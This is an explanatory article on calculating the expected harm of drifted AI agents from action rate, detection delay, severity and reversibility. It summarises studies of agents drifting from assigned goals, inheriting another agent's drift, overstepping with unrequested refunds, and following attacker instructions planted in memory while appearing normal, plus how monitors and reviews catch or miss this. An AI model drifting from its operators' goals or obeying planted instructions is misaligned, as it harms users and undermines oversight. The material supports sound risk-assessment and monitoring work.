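# Expected harm from drifted AI agents: action rate, detection delay and reversibility

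## What is a drifted agent, and what happens between drift and repair?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, pursues a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out with software tools. It can search files, run code, send email or move money, and may work for hours or weeks without a person approving each step. A drifted agent is one whose behaviour has moved away from what its operators intended, and it keeps acting until someone notices and stops it. The damage it does depends on how fast it acts, how long it goes unnoticed, how bad each harmful action is and how much of the damage can't be undone. Reliability engineers have long reasoned this way about failing machines, and incident responders about breached networks. Much of their arithmetic applies to agents, though their terms need some care.

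Most of an agent's steps change nothing outside its own working memory. The agent reads a document, works through a plan, or drafts a reply and discards it. A consequential action is a step that changes something outside that memory, such as sending a message, making a payment or editing a record. The distinction is not always obvious. A web search resembles reading, but a query that contains a customer's name also sends that name to someone else's server.

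Drift is a lasting change, after deployment, in what an agent pursues or permits itself to do, away from what its operators intended. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that learns from its stored records that refunds go together with good feedback, and begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Each refund is an ordinary action, but the aim behind it has changed, and that change persists.

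### How an agent comes to drift

When a company releases a language model, it normally freezes the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Other parts of an agent built on that model keep changing, and sometimes the weights do too.

Continued training is the most direct route to drift. Shao and colleagues studied two small open models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts. The researchers gave the models harmful requests every ten steps of a 200-step run, and the share of safe replies fell gradually. This decline was an unintended side effect of practising code. Another agent, which trained itself to operate a computer, avoided phishing sites at the start of training but not at the end.

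Stored memory can make an agent drift without any change to its weights. Many agents write notes after each task and read the relevant ones before the next. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect such notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful instructions. On one browser benchmark, the GPT-4o agent carried out 37% of the harmful instructions before it had any notes and 50% afterwards. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent went from 17% to 23%, and the rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts alone caused the rise, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate was 38%. Their explanation is that notes from completed tasks record how to get things done but not when to decline. The change counts as drift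 rather than a temporary fluctuation because no model returned to its original rate as notes kept accumulating during use. However, these percentages apply only to harmful instructions, which an agent doing ordinary office work may rarely receive.

An agent's memory can also shift when the agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how each summary loses a little information, so that a stored preference can end up stronger or weaker than the one the user expressed.

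Some agents can edit their own instructions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with access to email and financial services. OpenClaw loads files on its memory, identity and behaviour at the start of every session and updates those files itself, so one changed line applies to every later session.

A model update can cause drift without any action by the operator. When the supplier replaces the underlying model with a new version, the agent may refuse different requests than it did the day before. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists model updates among several places where a shift can enter a deployed system, along with the document retrieval component, the tools and the refusal policy.

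Shao and colleagues also tested the tools that agents make or download, and found security holes in many of them. An insecure tool seems closer to an ordinary defect than to drift, because the agent's aims have not changed, but the harm would accumulate in the same way.

### Tests of goal drift

Several experiments build on a stock-trading simulation by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), described in *Technical Report*. In it, a language model managed an invented firm's portfolio with one assigned goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its holdings low. News items and emails then nudged it towards profit without instructing it to switch. The drift score is the difference between a run without this pressure and a run with it, so an agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the first and 60% in the second would score 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree.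 When the assigned goal was profit and the prompt was plainly worded, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A sterner prompt lowered them significantly.

The same experiment had a second score, for inaction, which went up when an agent finished a temporary task but failed to sell the stocks it had bought for that task. Estimates of harm that count consequential actions miss this kind of neglect.

Those models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with newer models, all of which kept to their assigned goal through 30 steps of pressure; only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. They then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them continue from it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept reliably to the assigned goal. This second result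 is more worrying for anyone who lets one agent continue another's unfinished work.

GPT-5 mini did much worse in a different setting. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a standing instruction. In one case, the instruction was to keep payment software fast by skipping a repeated login check, but the code contained planted comments in favor of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, and by the ninth task it broke the instruction in all ten runs. But in doing so, it put a security check back into payment software. An agent can therefore drift a long way from its instructions while few of its actions do harm, so any estimate of harm has to treat the harmful share of actions as a separate quantity.

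All three experiments took place within a single session, and none shows that the change would outlast it. They measure a tendency, which becomes drift in the full sense if the session runs for days or the agent writes the new behaviour into its memory. The scores are also hard to compare. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the proposed measures of goal drift as early and non-standardized.

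### Errors, attacks and faults present at release

An agent that misreads one invoice and overpays it has made an error. Nothing in the agent has changed, it handles the next invoice correctly, and the exposure was limited to one action. Xie makes a similar distinction, describing the shifts that monitoring should catch as regime changes rather than isolated errors.

In an attack, an outsider deliberately changes the agent's behaviour, and the result can look very much like drift. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests a case where a malicious instruction in a message or web page gets into an agent's memory. The testers remove the original text and open a new session with a legitimate task. Agents often completed the task with no detectable anomaly, while their decisions followed the attacker's intent. Investigators can in principle date when such an attack entered the system, but the attacker may be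 working to hide the signs. Some papers also call this drift. *DriftGuard* (2026), for example, counts memories that adversaries have planted as "memory drift".

An agent can also be misaligned at release, pursuing the wrong thing from its first day. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) distinguishes such training-time failures from erosion after deployment. The onset is easy to date because it coincides with the release. Detection is harder because there was never a period of good behaviour to compare against, so a monitor that looks for change will find none.

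The same exposure calculation applies to all four cases, because a thousand wrong payments cost the same whatever caused them. The cause does affect where investigators look for the start of the drift and which signs they can expect to find.

### The five moments of a drift episode

A drift episode starts when an agent begins to drift and ends when the effects of the drift are repaired. The example below is invented and uses the refund agent from above.

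| Moment | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Monday 09:00 | The agent stores a note that refunds bring good ratings, and starts offering them unasked |
| Alarm | Wednesday 15:00 | An automatic spending check flags the refund total |
| Stop | Wednesday 21:00 | The last unwarranted refund goes out |
| Repair begun | Thursday 09:00 | Staff start deleting the note and cancelling refunds that have not yet settled |
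| Repair finished | Friday 17:00 | Staff have corrected everything that they can correct |

The detection delay, Td, is the 54 hours from onset to alarm. The stopping delay, Ts, is the 6 hours from the alarm to the last harmful action. Suppose a manager read the alert at 18:00 and switched the agent off at 19:00, but refunds already in the payment queue kept going out until 21:00. The stop would be at 21:00, when the harmful actions ended. Td and Ts add up to the exposure window, T, which is 60 hours. The recovery time, R, is the 44 hours from the stop to the end of the repair, including the night when nobody worked on the problem. The whole episode lasts 104 hours.

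Repair means fixing both the agent and its effects, and the agent may be harder to fix. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a model a self-description that called for caution, replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the model build up memories under the new text before restoring the old description. On a scale where the original behaviour scored 2.0 and the altered behaviour 7.0, the restored agent scored 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment was small, with five tasks, one model family and another language model as judge. A follow-up with two model families found an effect in the same direction, but it could not separate the effect of the memories from the effect of any change to the prompt. Still, if an operator resets the visible instructions and restarts the agent, the harmful actions may resume, and Wednesday at 21:00 would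 then not count as the time they stopped.

### Mean times, and the trouble with MTTR

Reliability engineers summarise many episodes by their averages. Mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average detection delay. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time from one failure to the next, though some engineers count only the healthy time in between and others include the repair. MTBF indicates how often episodes happen but doesn't measure how bad each one gets.

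MTTR is ambiguous because it can stand for "mean time to" repair, recover, restore or respond. In the refund episode, a team that reads it as "respond" might report 6 hours, from the alarm until the refunds stopped. Another team might count only the repair period and report 32 hours. Counting from the alarm until everything is back in order gives 50 hours, and counting from the onset gives 104. A team that reads it as "restore" could stop counting before any repair was complete, if staff took over refunds by hand on Wednesday night. Two companies with identical incidents can therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 17, and readers cannot compare them without knowing when each company started and stopped counting.

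The ambiguity appears even within a single paper. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025), which adapts the measure to groups of AI agents, gives the classical meaning as the expected time between a failure and full restoration of service. Its own formula starts the clock when the system detects the fault, but it later splits the same interval into time to detect, time to decide and time to execute, which includes the detection delay. The starting point may hardly matter in a simulation where the software catches a fault almost at once. In the refund episode, the interval is 50 hours if measured from detection and 104 hours if measured from the failure.

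A deeper mismatch with the older usage is that MTTR and MTBF were developed for machines that are either working or down, and a server that is down does nothing. As Or points out, a system of agents may remain "up" while its reasoning has diverged. He nevertheless combines the two averages into a single score, one minus recovery time divided by time between faults. This treats every hour of recovery alike, so a drifted agent that makes ten payments an hour would get the same score as one that makes ten thousand. An estimate of harm therefore has to include the rate of action as well as the recovery time.

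### Why the onset is hard to date

The onset is the only one of the five moments that nobody sees happen. In the statistics of change detection, which Xie applies to language models, the monitor's alarm time is the first moment at which a running statistic crosses a chosen threshold, but the time of the change is unknown. Investigators reconstruct it later from logs, usually by working back to the first wrong action, though the drift can have begun earlier. If the refund agent had stored its note on a Saturday and no customer had written in before Monday, the drift would have been two days older than its first symptom. An operator who keeps no earlier copies of the agent's memory may never find the date. Episodes that nobody discovers have no recorded detection delay, so published averages of MTTD leave out the worst cases.

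Gradual drift may have no single onset to find. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to detect and correct in real time because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The declining safety scores that Shao and colleagues recorded during self-training fit this pattern. The rising curve for GPT-5 mini is weaker evidence of gradual drift than it looks, because Saebo and colleagues averaged ten runs, and ten agents that each switched abruptly at different tasks would produce the same smooth curve.

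When drift is gradual, investigators have to choose a threshold that marks its onset, and the choice affects the estimate. Suppose an agent takes 100 consequential actions an hour, and the harmful share climbs steadily from zero to 10% over the 100 hours before the alarm. The agent takes 500 harmful actions in that time. If investigators date the onset from the hour when the share passed 5%, they halve the measured detection delay and count 375 harmful actions, leaving out a quarter of the total.

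## How is the expected harm of one drift episode calculated?

The calculation starts from a count of harmful actions. A drifted agent takes r consequential actions an hour, a fraction p of them do harm because of the drift, and the agent carries on for T hours. The expected number of harmful actions is the product of the three:

harmful actions = r × p × T

T is the exposure window, which is the detection delay plus the stopping delay (Td + Ts). *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring and regulating the risk of a running AI system, splits the expected time from onset to containment in the same way. The split holds for averages even if slow detection and slow stopping tend to occur together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

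### From a count to a cost

If nobody repairs anything, every harmful action costs its full severity s, and the harm is r × p × T × s.

Repair lowers the bill but doesn't remove it. A fraction f of the harmful actions is irreversible, and each of these still costs s. Staff can reverse the remaining fraction, 1 − f, but the reversal takes working hours and bank fees, and perhaps an apology with a voucher. The repair cost k expresses this as a fraction of severity, so a reversed action costs k × s. The expected harm H of one episode is then:

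H = r × p × T × s × [f + k(1 − f)]

If reversal were free, k would be zero and the bracket would reduce to f. Expected harm would then be the four-factor product of rate, delay, severity and irreversible share, with the rate counting only harmful actions. If reversal cost as much as the harm itself, k and the bracket would both be 1, and being able to undo an action would not reduce expected harm. Values of k above 1 shouldn't arise in practice, because an operator who would have to spend $80 to recover a $20 payment can accept the $20 loss instead.

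H is in dollars because actions per hour times hours gives actions, p converts these to harmful actions, and s is in dollars per harmful action. Checking the units will catch a rate per minute multiplied by a delay in hours. An analyst who multiplies the bracket by a severity figure that already allows for recovered money subtracts the recoveries twice, and a unit check won't reveal this error because f and k have no units.

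### A worked example

A hypothetical company runs many copies of one agent on its customer accounts. The values below are invented except the irreversible share, which comes from data on real agents. The detection delay is the average under an invented monitoring arrangement.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate, all copies together | r | 1,000 an hour |
| Harmful share | p | 2% |
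| Detection delay | Td | 5.6 hours |
| Stopping delay | Ts | 2 hours |
| Severity | s | $500 per harmful action |
| Irreversible share | f | 0.8% |
| Repair cost | k | 5% of severity |

The exposure window is 7.6 hours, so the episode produces 1,000 × 0.02 × 7.6 = 152 harmful actions. Without any repair, these would cost $76,000. The bracket is 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.992 = 0.0576, which reduces the expected harm to about $4,400, made up of about $600 in irreversible loss and $3,800 in repair.

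The four-factor product alone would have given $600 and missed 86% of the cost. Repair makes up more than half of the cost whenever k is greater than f/(1 − f), which is 0.81% here, or about $4 per harmful action. Almost any correction that involves a person costs more than that, so when irreversible actions are rare and no worse than the others, most of the expected cost is repair.

These figures are averages over many episodes. The expected number of irreversible actions is 1.2, but if each harmful action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 30% of episodes contain none. If every harmful action costs exactly $500, the irreversible loss in a single episode is a multiple of $500 (possibly zero), so it never equals the $600 average.

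The agent takes 20 harmful actions an hour at an average cost of $28.80 each, so every hour of exposure adds $576. The two-hour stopping delay accounts for $1,152 of the total.

### What has to hold for the formula to work

The formula uses one number for each factor, although most factors vary in practice. An agent's action rate, for example, varies with its workload. An average rate is good enough if it is taken over the exposure window itself. An agent that averages 1,000 actions an hour over a week might take 3,000 an hour during office hours. If the drift starts and stops within office hours on a single day, the weekly average gives a third of the actual number of actions.

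Shortening the exposure window has a larger effect when the harmful share is growing. In the earlier example of gradual drift, the share climbed steadily to 10% over 100 hours, and the agent took 500 harmful actions. If the same agent stops after 50 hours, the share has reached only 5% and averaged 2.5%, so the agent has taken 125 harmful actions, a quarter as many in half the time. When the share grows steadily, the number of harmful actions rises with the square of the exposure window, so an estimate with a constant p underestimates the benefit of early detection.

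Multiplying the averages of several factors gives the average harm only if the factors vary independently across episodes. For example, if fast-acting agents also tend to go unnoticed for longer, the product underestimates the average harm.

The calculation also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action. But three wrong emails may annoy a customer only slightly more than one, and a hundred wrong transfers may lead a bank to close the company's account when no single transfer would have.

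Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, raise a more basic objection to adding everything up in dollars. One session with an agent can leak passwords, misdirect money and break a regulation, and they see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar. They argue that fixing one hides a value judgement inside a constant, so their own model keeps each kind of harm separate. A company can do the same with the formula above by calculating H separately for each kind of harm, using the p and s for that kind. A single dollar total seems safest for comparing two ways of monitoring the same agent, because any error in the exchange rate affects both sides of the comparison.

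### From one episode to a year

The expected harm for a year is H times the expected number of episodes in that year. If the agent in the example drifts once every 90 days on average, it has about four episodes a year, and the expected annual harm is about $17,800.

Google engineers who advise customers on reliability use a very similar sum. They had first sorted risks into a grid of likelihood against impact, but most risks landed in the same "common, damaging" cell, which gave no help in ranking them. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes the replacement:

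expected annual loss = (MTTD + MTTR) × (365.25 / MTBF) × percentage of users affected

MTTR here means the time it takes to fix a problem once it has reached someone who can fix it. The number of incidents a year is 365 divided by MTBF in days. The full calculation gives a result in minutes of poor service.

This sum includes the time until the repair is finished, because a broken service affects its users until then. But a drifted agent stops adding harm at its last harmful action, so the drift formula leaves out the recovery time R and accounts for recovery through k instead. This is correct only if the operator keeps the agent switched off during the repair. If the agent keeps acting harmfully while staff investigate, those hours belong in the stopping delay.

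Running many copies of an agent can lead to double counting. If ten copies share the memory that changed, they drift together, and their actions all belong in r. If each copy has its own memory and drifts separately, but as often as the shared memory would, there are ten times as many episodes, each with a tenth of the rate. The expected annual total is the same in both cases if the exposure windows are equally long. An analyst who counts the ten copies in both the rate and the number of episodes gets a total ten times too high.

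Brown warns against treating such results as precise, since the inputs are often guesses, and recommends aiming for inputs that are right to within an order of magnitude. If r, p, T and s could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in the worst case. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of about nine would be more typical. The $17,800 could then easily be $2,000 or $160,000.

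### How periodic review adds half an interval

Suppose someone reviews the agent's actions every A hours and always recognises drift. If drift is equally likely to begin at any moment between two reviews, the wait until the next review ranges from zero to A hours and averages A/2. A review every 8 hours therefore adds an average wait of 4 hours.

The rule fails if the onset of drift is linked to the review schedule. If a supplier installs model updates every Monday right after the weekly review, drift caused by an update goes undetected for almost a week. Reviews that sometimes miss drift also increase the average delay, because each miss adds a whole interval.

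The A/2 rule shows how much extra reviews are worth. In the running example, an hour of exposure costs $576. Reviewing every 4 hours instead of every 8 shortens the average wait by 2 hours, which saves $1,152 an episode and about $4,700 a year. It also requires about 1,100 more reviews a year, so the change saves money only if each review costs less than about $4.30. Having a person read the logs costs more than that, but an automatic check might not.

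Engineers use the same half-interval for safety equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, including devices such as a valve that has to shut when a tank is about to overflow. The valve is idle most of the time, so if it seizes, nobody knows until someone tests it or the tank overfills. The standard uses the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the device doesn't work when needed. For a single device with λ hidden failures an hour and a test every τ hours, this is about λτ/2.

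Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the formula by averaging over one test interval. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when failures are rare. The chance rises almost linearly to λτ just before the next test, so its average is about λτ/2. This average is also the fraction of time the device is out of order.

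The mean downtime of a hidden failure is τ/2 plus the mean repair time, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Chapter 8. PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. For an agent, the matching sum is A/2 plus the stopping delay. In one of their examples, a safety valve in an undersea well fails 8 times in a million hours. Operators test it every six months, and a repair takes a month because a rig has to come out. On average, a failure lasts three months before a test finds it and another month until it is repaired. The valve is out of order about 1.8% of the time because of undiscovered failures and about 0.6% because of repairs.

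Frequent reviews help only with the kinds of drift they can detect. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years. The valve's average probability of failing when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find just over half of the failures, lowers this to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test would leave it at 0.014, because only the full test can find the remaining failures. Similarly, if an operator checks an agent's spending every minute but reads its emails once a month, drift that shows only in the emails can go unnoticed for up to a month.

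The average wait of half an interval also applies to agents, but the probability that an agent is drifted at a given moment is a poor guide to the damage. HSE restricts the safety-equipment formula to devices that are needed no more than once a year. A seized valve does no harm until the tank overfills, whereas a drifted agent can do harm continually. In the running example, the agent is drifted for 31 hours a year, or 0.35% of the time. That would be an excellent figure for a valve, but the agent takes more than 600 harmful actions in those hours.

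### Two published formulas for harm from AI systems

Some guidance on agents lists the factors that affect expected harm but doesn't multiply them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, for example, bases the need for monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Two papers from 2026 do multiply factors, but their basic formulas leave out time.

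Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give the expected loss per decision as:

P(F) × P(H given F and A) × E[S given H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, for instance by approving a loan it should have refused. The middle term is the chance that the failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S given H] is the average loss when harm occurs. In the paper's invented example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, 85% of the failures go through without a person stopping them, and each failure that goes through costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1,275 per application, or about $1.3 million a month. If human reviewers let only 15% of the failures through, the expected monthly loss falls to $225,000.

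The first two terms together correspond to the harmful share p, and the average loss corresponds to s. Keeping the first two terms separate shows whether a company should improve the model or the checks on its output. The number of decisions enters afterwards as a monthly volume, in place of r × T. Reversibility has no separate term either. Srivastava and Sah assume at one point that harm is certain once a failed output goes out, so a later reversal can only appear as a lower average loss.

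Detection speed affects the result only through A, which the paper defines as the highest of three scores for who makes the decision, how hard the system is to override, and how slowly people notice failures. An agent that decides for itself gets the maximum decision score of 1, so A stays at 1 and better monitoring doesn't change the result. Srivastava and Sah mention averaging the scores as an alternative, which would let faster detection lower A.

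Srivastava and Sah's main case shows what a time term would add. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a five-minute kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, assuming the chance of harm given a failure dropped to 0.15. If the firm lost money at a steady rate, which it may not have, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. This time-based estimate needs no assumption about how automation affects the chance of harm.

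Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount outstanding. For agents, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, meaning the number of records, accounts or dollars the action can reach. The drift formula has no separate term for blast radius because the average loss s already depends on how far an action reaches.

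They reduce severity by a factor for recoverability, which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If these chances were 90% and 80%, recoverability would be 72%, and 28% of the loss would remain. This improves on a fixed irreversible share because it accounts for detection delay. If staff can reverse an action only within an hour but take 5.6 hours to notice it, the action is in effect irreversible. But the formula omits repair costs, so it counts a remedied action as no loss, even though repair makes up most of the loss in the running example.

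For the probability of a harmful action, Nagaraj and Lee use 1 − (1 − h)^n, where h is the chance of harm at each step and n (their T) is the number of steps before a review. Doubling the number of steps can at most double this probability, so they are mistaken in stating that it raises the probability "super-linearly" (more than doubles it) when h is small. If q is the chance of getting through n steps without harm, the chance of getting through 2n steps is q². The probability of harm goes from 1 − q to 1 − q², which equals (1 − q)(1 + q), so doubling the steps multiplies it by 1 + q, which can't exceed 2. With two of their illustrative values, a 0.4% chance per step and 12 steps, doubling to 24 steps raises the probability from 4.7% to 9.2%. With the 18% per step that they use for an agent under attack, it rises from 91% to 99%.

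Another drawback of using the probability of at least one harmful action is that it quickly approaches 100% for fast agents. In the running example, it passes 99% after 228 actions, or less than 14 minutes, when the expected number of harmful actions is about five. Over the next seven hours, the probability hardly changes, while the expected count rises to 152. Nagaraj and Lee address this in a later chapter by modelling harmful actions as arriving at a certain rate over time. In that model, their original formula is the limit for rare events and needs a correction when several harms can occur. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour, the expected count is the better starting point.

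Published test results are hard to convert into either h or p. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which examines 22 incident reports and 102 multi-step safety evaluations, explains that a failure rate measured at one step limit isn't enough to calculate the risk at each step, because a run can also end early when the agent finishes the task or safely gives up. Suppose that 20% of runs go wrong under a limit of 50 steps. If the agents typically had all 50 steps in which to go wrong, the risk is about 0.45% per step. If the runs typically ended after 10 steps, it is about 2.2%. Using the wrong figure as the harmful share would make the expected harm about five times too high or too low.

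## How fast do AI agents act, and how much can each action do?

The running example assumed 1,000 consequential actions an hour and a $500 loss from each harmful one. An operator who wants real values will rarely find the action rate r in a log, because logs record every step, including the many that change nothing outside the agent. Splitting the rate into three parts makes it easier to estimate:

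r = copies running × steps per copy per hour × consequential share of steps

If 200 copies each took 50 steps an hour, and a tenth of those steps were consequential, they would produce the 1,000 actions in the example. "Copies running" means the average number at work at once, so an agent idle half the day counts as half a copy.

The number of agent copies is probably growing fastest. Each copy is also getting faster, but by much less. In software development, the share of actions that are consequential appears to be falling, because agents take more steps for every result that reaches a user. Most of the evidence comes from coding, and much of it is one-time measurements and forecasts.

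### Steps per copy

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, and on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but they analysed each API call in isolation because they couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same piece of work. Claude classified the data, for instance by whether a person was involved in a call, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

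In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile (the length only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. The later decline may have come from an influx of new users, since their number doubled between January and mid-February.

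Turn length measures how long an agent works before it returns to a person. It matters more for the exposure window than for the action rate, since calculating a rate also requires the number of actions per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. Novices' prompts led to about 5 actions and experts' prompts to about 12.

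Ten actions in 45 seconds would be 800 an hour. The actual hourly average is lower, partly because the ten is a mean and the 45 seconds is a median, and a few very long turns make the mean turn much longer than the median one. The agent also does nothing while the user reads its answer and types the next prompt.

Figures that Anthropic released in September 2026 give a much lower rate. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. August has 744 hours, which makes about 22 million agent-hours and roughly 45 decisions per agent per hour. The true rate is higher if the billion was only a sample, and lower if it includes decisions made on other platforms. A rate between 45 and 800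 steps an hour seems a reasonable starting point for an operator who has no logs yet.

Faster models let agents take more steps per hour. Anthropic offers a mode of its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version. Steps per hour probably increase by less than that, because an agent also waits for its tools, and a faster model doesn't shorten a ten-minute test suite.

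Requiring a person to approve each step slows an agent down far more. If each approval takes ten seconds, the agent can't exceed 360 steps an hour, however fast the model is. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

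On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks tend to have the most steps, so the agents that act most between check-ins are also the ones people supervise least closely.

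### The number of copies

If 30,000 agents each make 45 decisions an hour, together they make about 1.3 million. If 1% of those are consequential, the agents take over 13,000 consequential actions an hour, 13 times the rate in the running example. But that total applies only if all the agents drift together. Under the same assumptions, a single drifted agent would take less than one consequential action every two hours. The number of copies that drift together can therefore matter more than how fast each one acts.

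*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect measure of growth in agent use. The study followed a mid-sized company that makes business software and placed no limit on its developers' use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Part of the increase came from developers who switched from Cursor, a rival tool that the company retired in February 2026, and some may reflect more expensive models. Faster output from each copy of Claude Code could hardly account for the rest, so developers were probably running more copies, or running them for longer.

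Forecasts also suggest that the number of agents will grow, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They are estimating capacity, and they also ask whether there will be enough work for so many agents. The consultancy Gartner expects the average Fortune 500 company to go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028, according to Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026). Most companies are far from that. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% said their companies used several agents in a coordinated way and at scale.

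### From steps to effects

More steps don't mean proportionally more effects on the outside world. He et al. found that while spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold, pull requests (proposed changes to a company's shared code) rose by a factor of about 1.7 per developer. Measured from early 2025, before management set a goal of doubling output, they rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. An operator who assumed that r grows in line with spending would have overestimated the growth in pull requests per developer by a factor of more than ten.

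Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work alone until a task is finished.

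| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared across four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four.

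They attribute this to the need for people to review code and decide what to release. When extra code is a poor substitute for this work, even an unlimited supply of code raises the number of releases only up to a limit. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

The action rate r has grown more than the figures for whole companies or developers show, because those figures include work that people used to do themselves, while r counts only what agents do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose 3.1 times, and the share the company labelled as AI-written went from near zero to about 90%, so the number written by AI grew far more than threefold.

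Releases are also too narrow a measure of consequential actions. A drifted agent can delete a shared file or send customer data to an outside server long before anyone considers a release. For most agents, the number of tool calls is an upper limit on the number of consequential actions, and the number of finished results is closer to a lower limit. Anthropic's February study gives another rough lower limit, since the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible must have changed something. An operator can get a better estimate by sorting a few hundred logged steps by hand into those that changed something outside the agent and those that didn't.

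Human review limits harm only where harmful actions have to pass through it, and it is becoming less common. A study by He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not rule out defects that nobody has noticed yet.

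People who run whole fleets of agents have even less of their work reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of those without detectable AI involvement had a formal review by another person, compared with less than 30% of those from fleet operators. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these people may always have worked with less review than others. But they now have many more agents, and when agents' changes take effect without review, extra steps can lead to extra effects much more directly.

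### How much damage one action can do

Severity, s, is harder to measure than speed. In Anthropic's February study, Claude rated the risk of each tool call from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. These scores rate the consequences if something goes wrong, so they are closer to s than to the harmful share p. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

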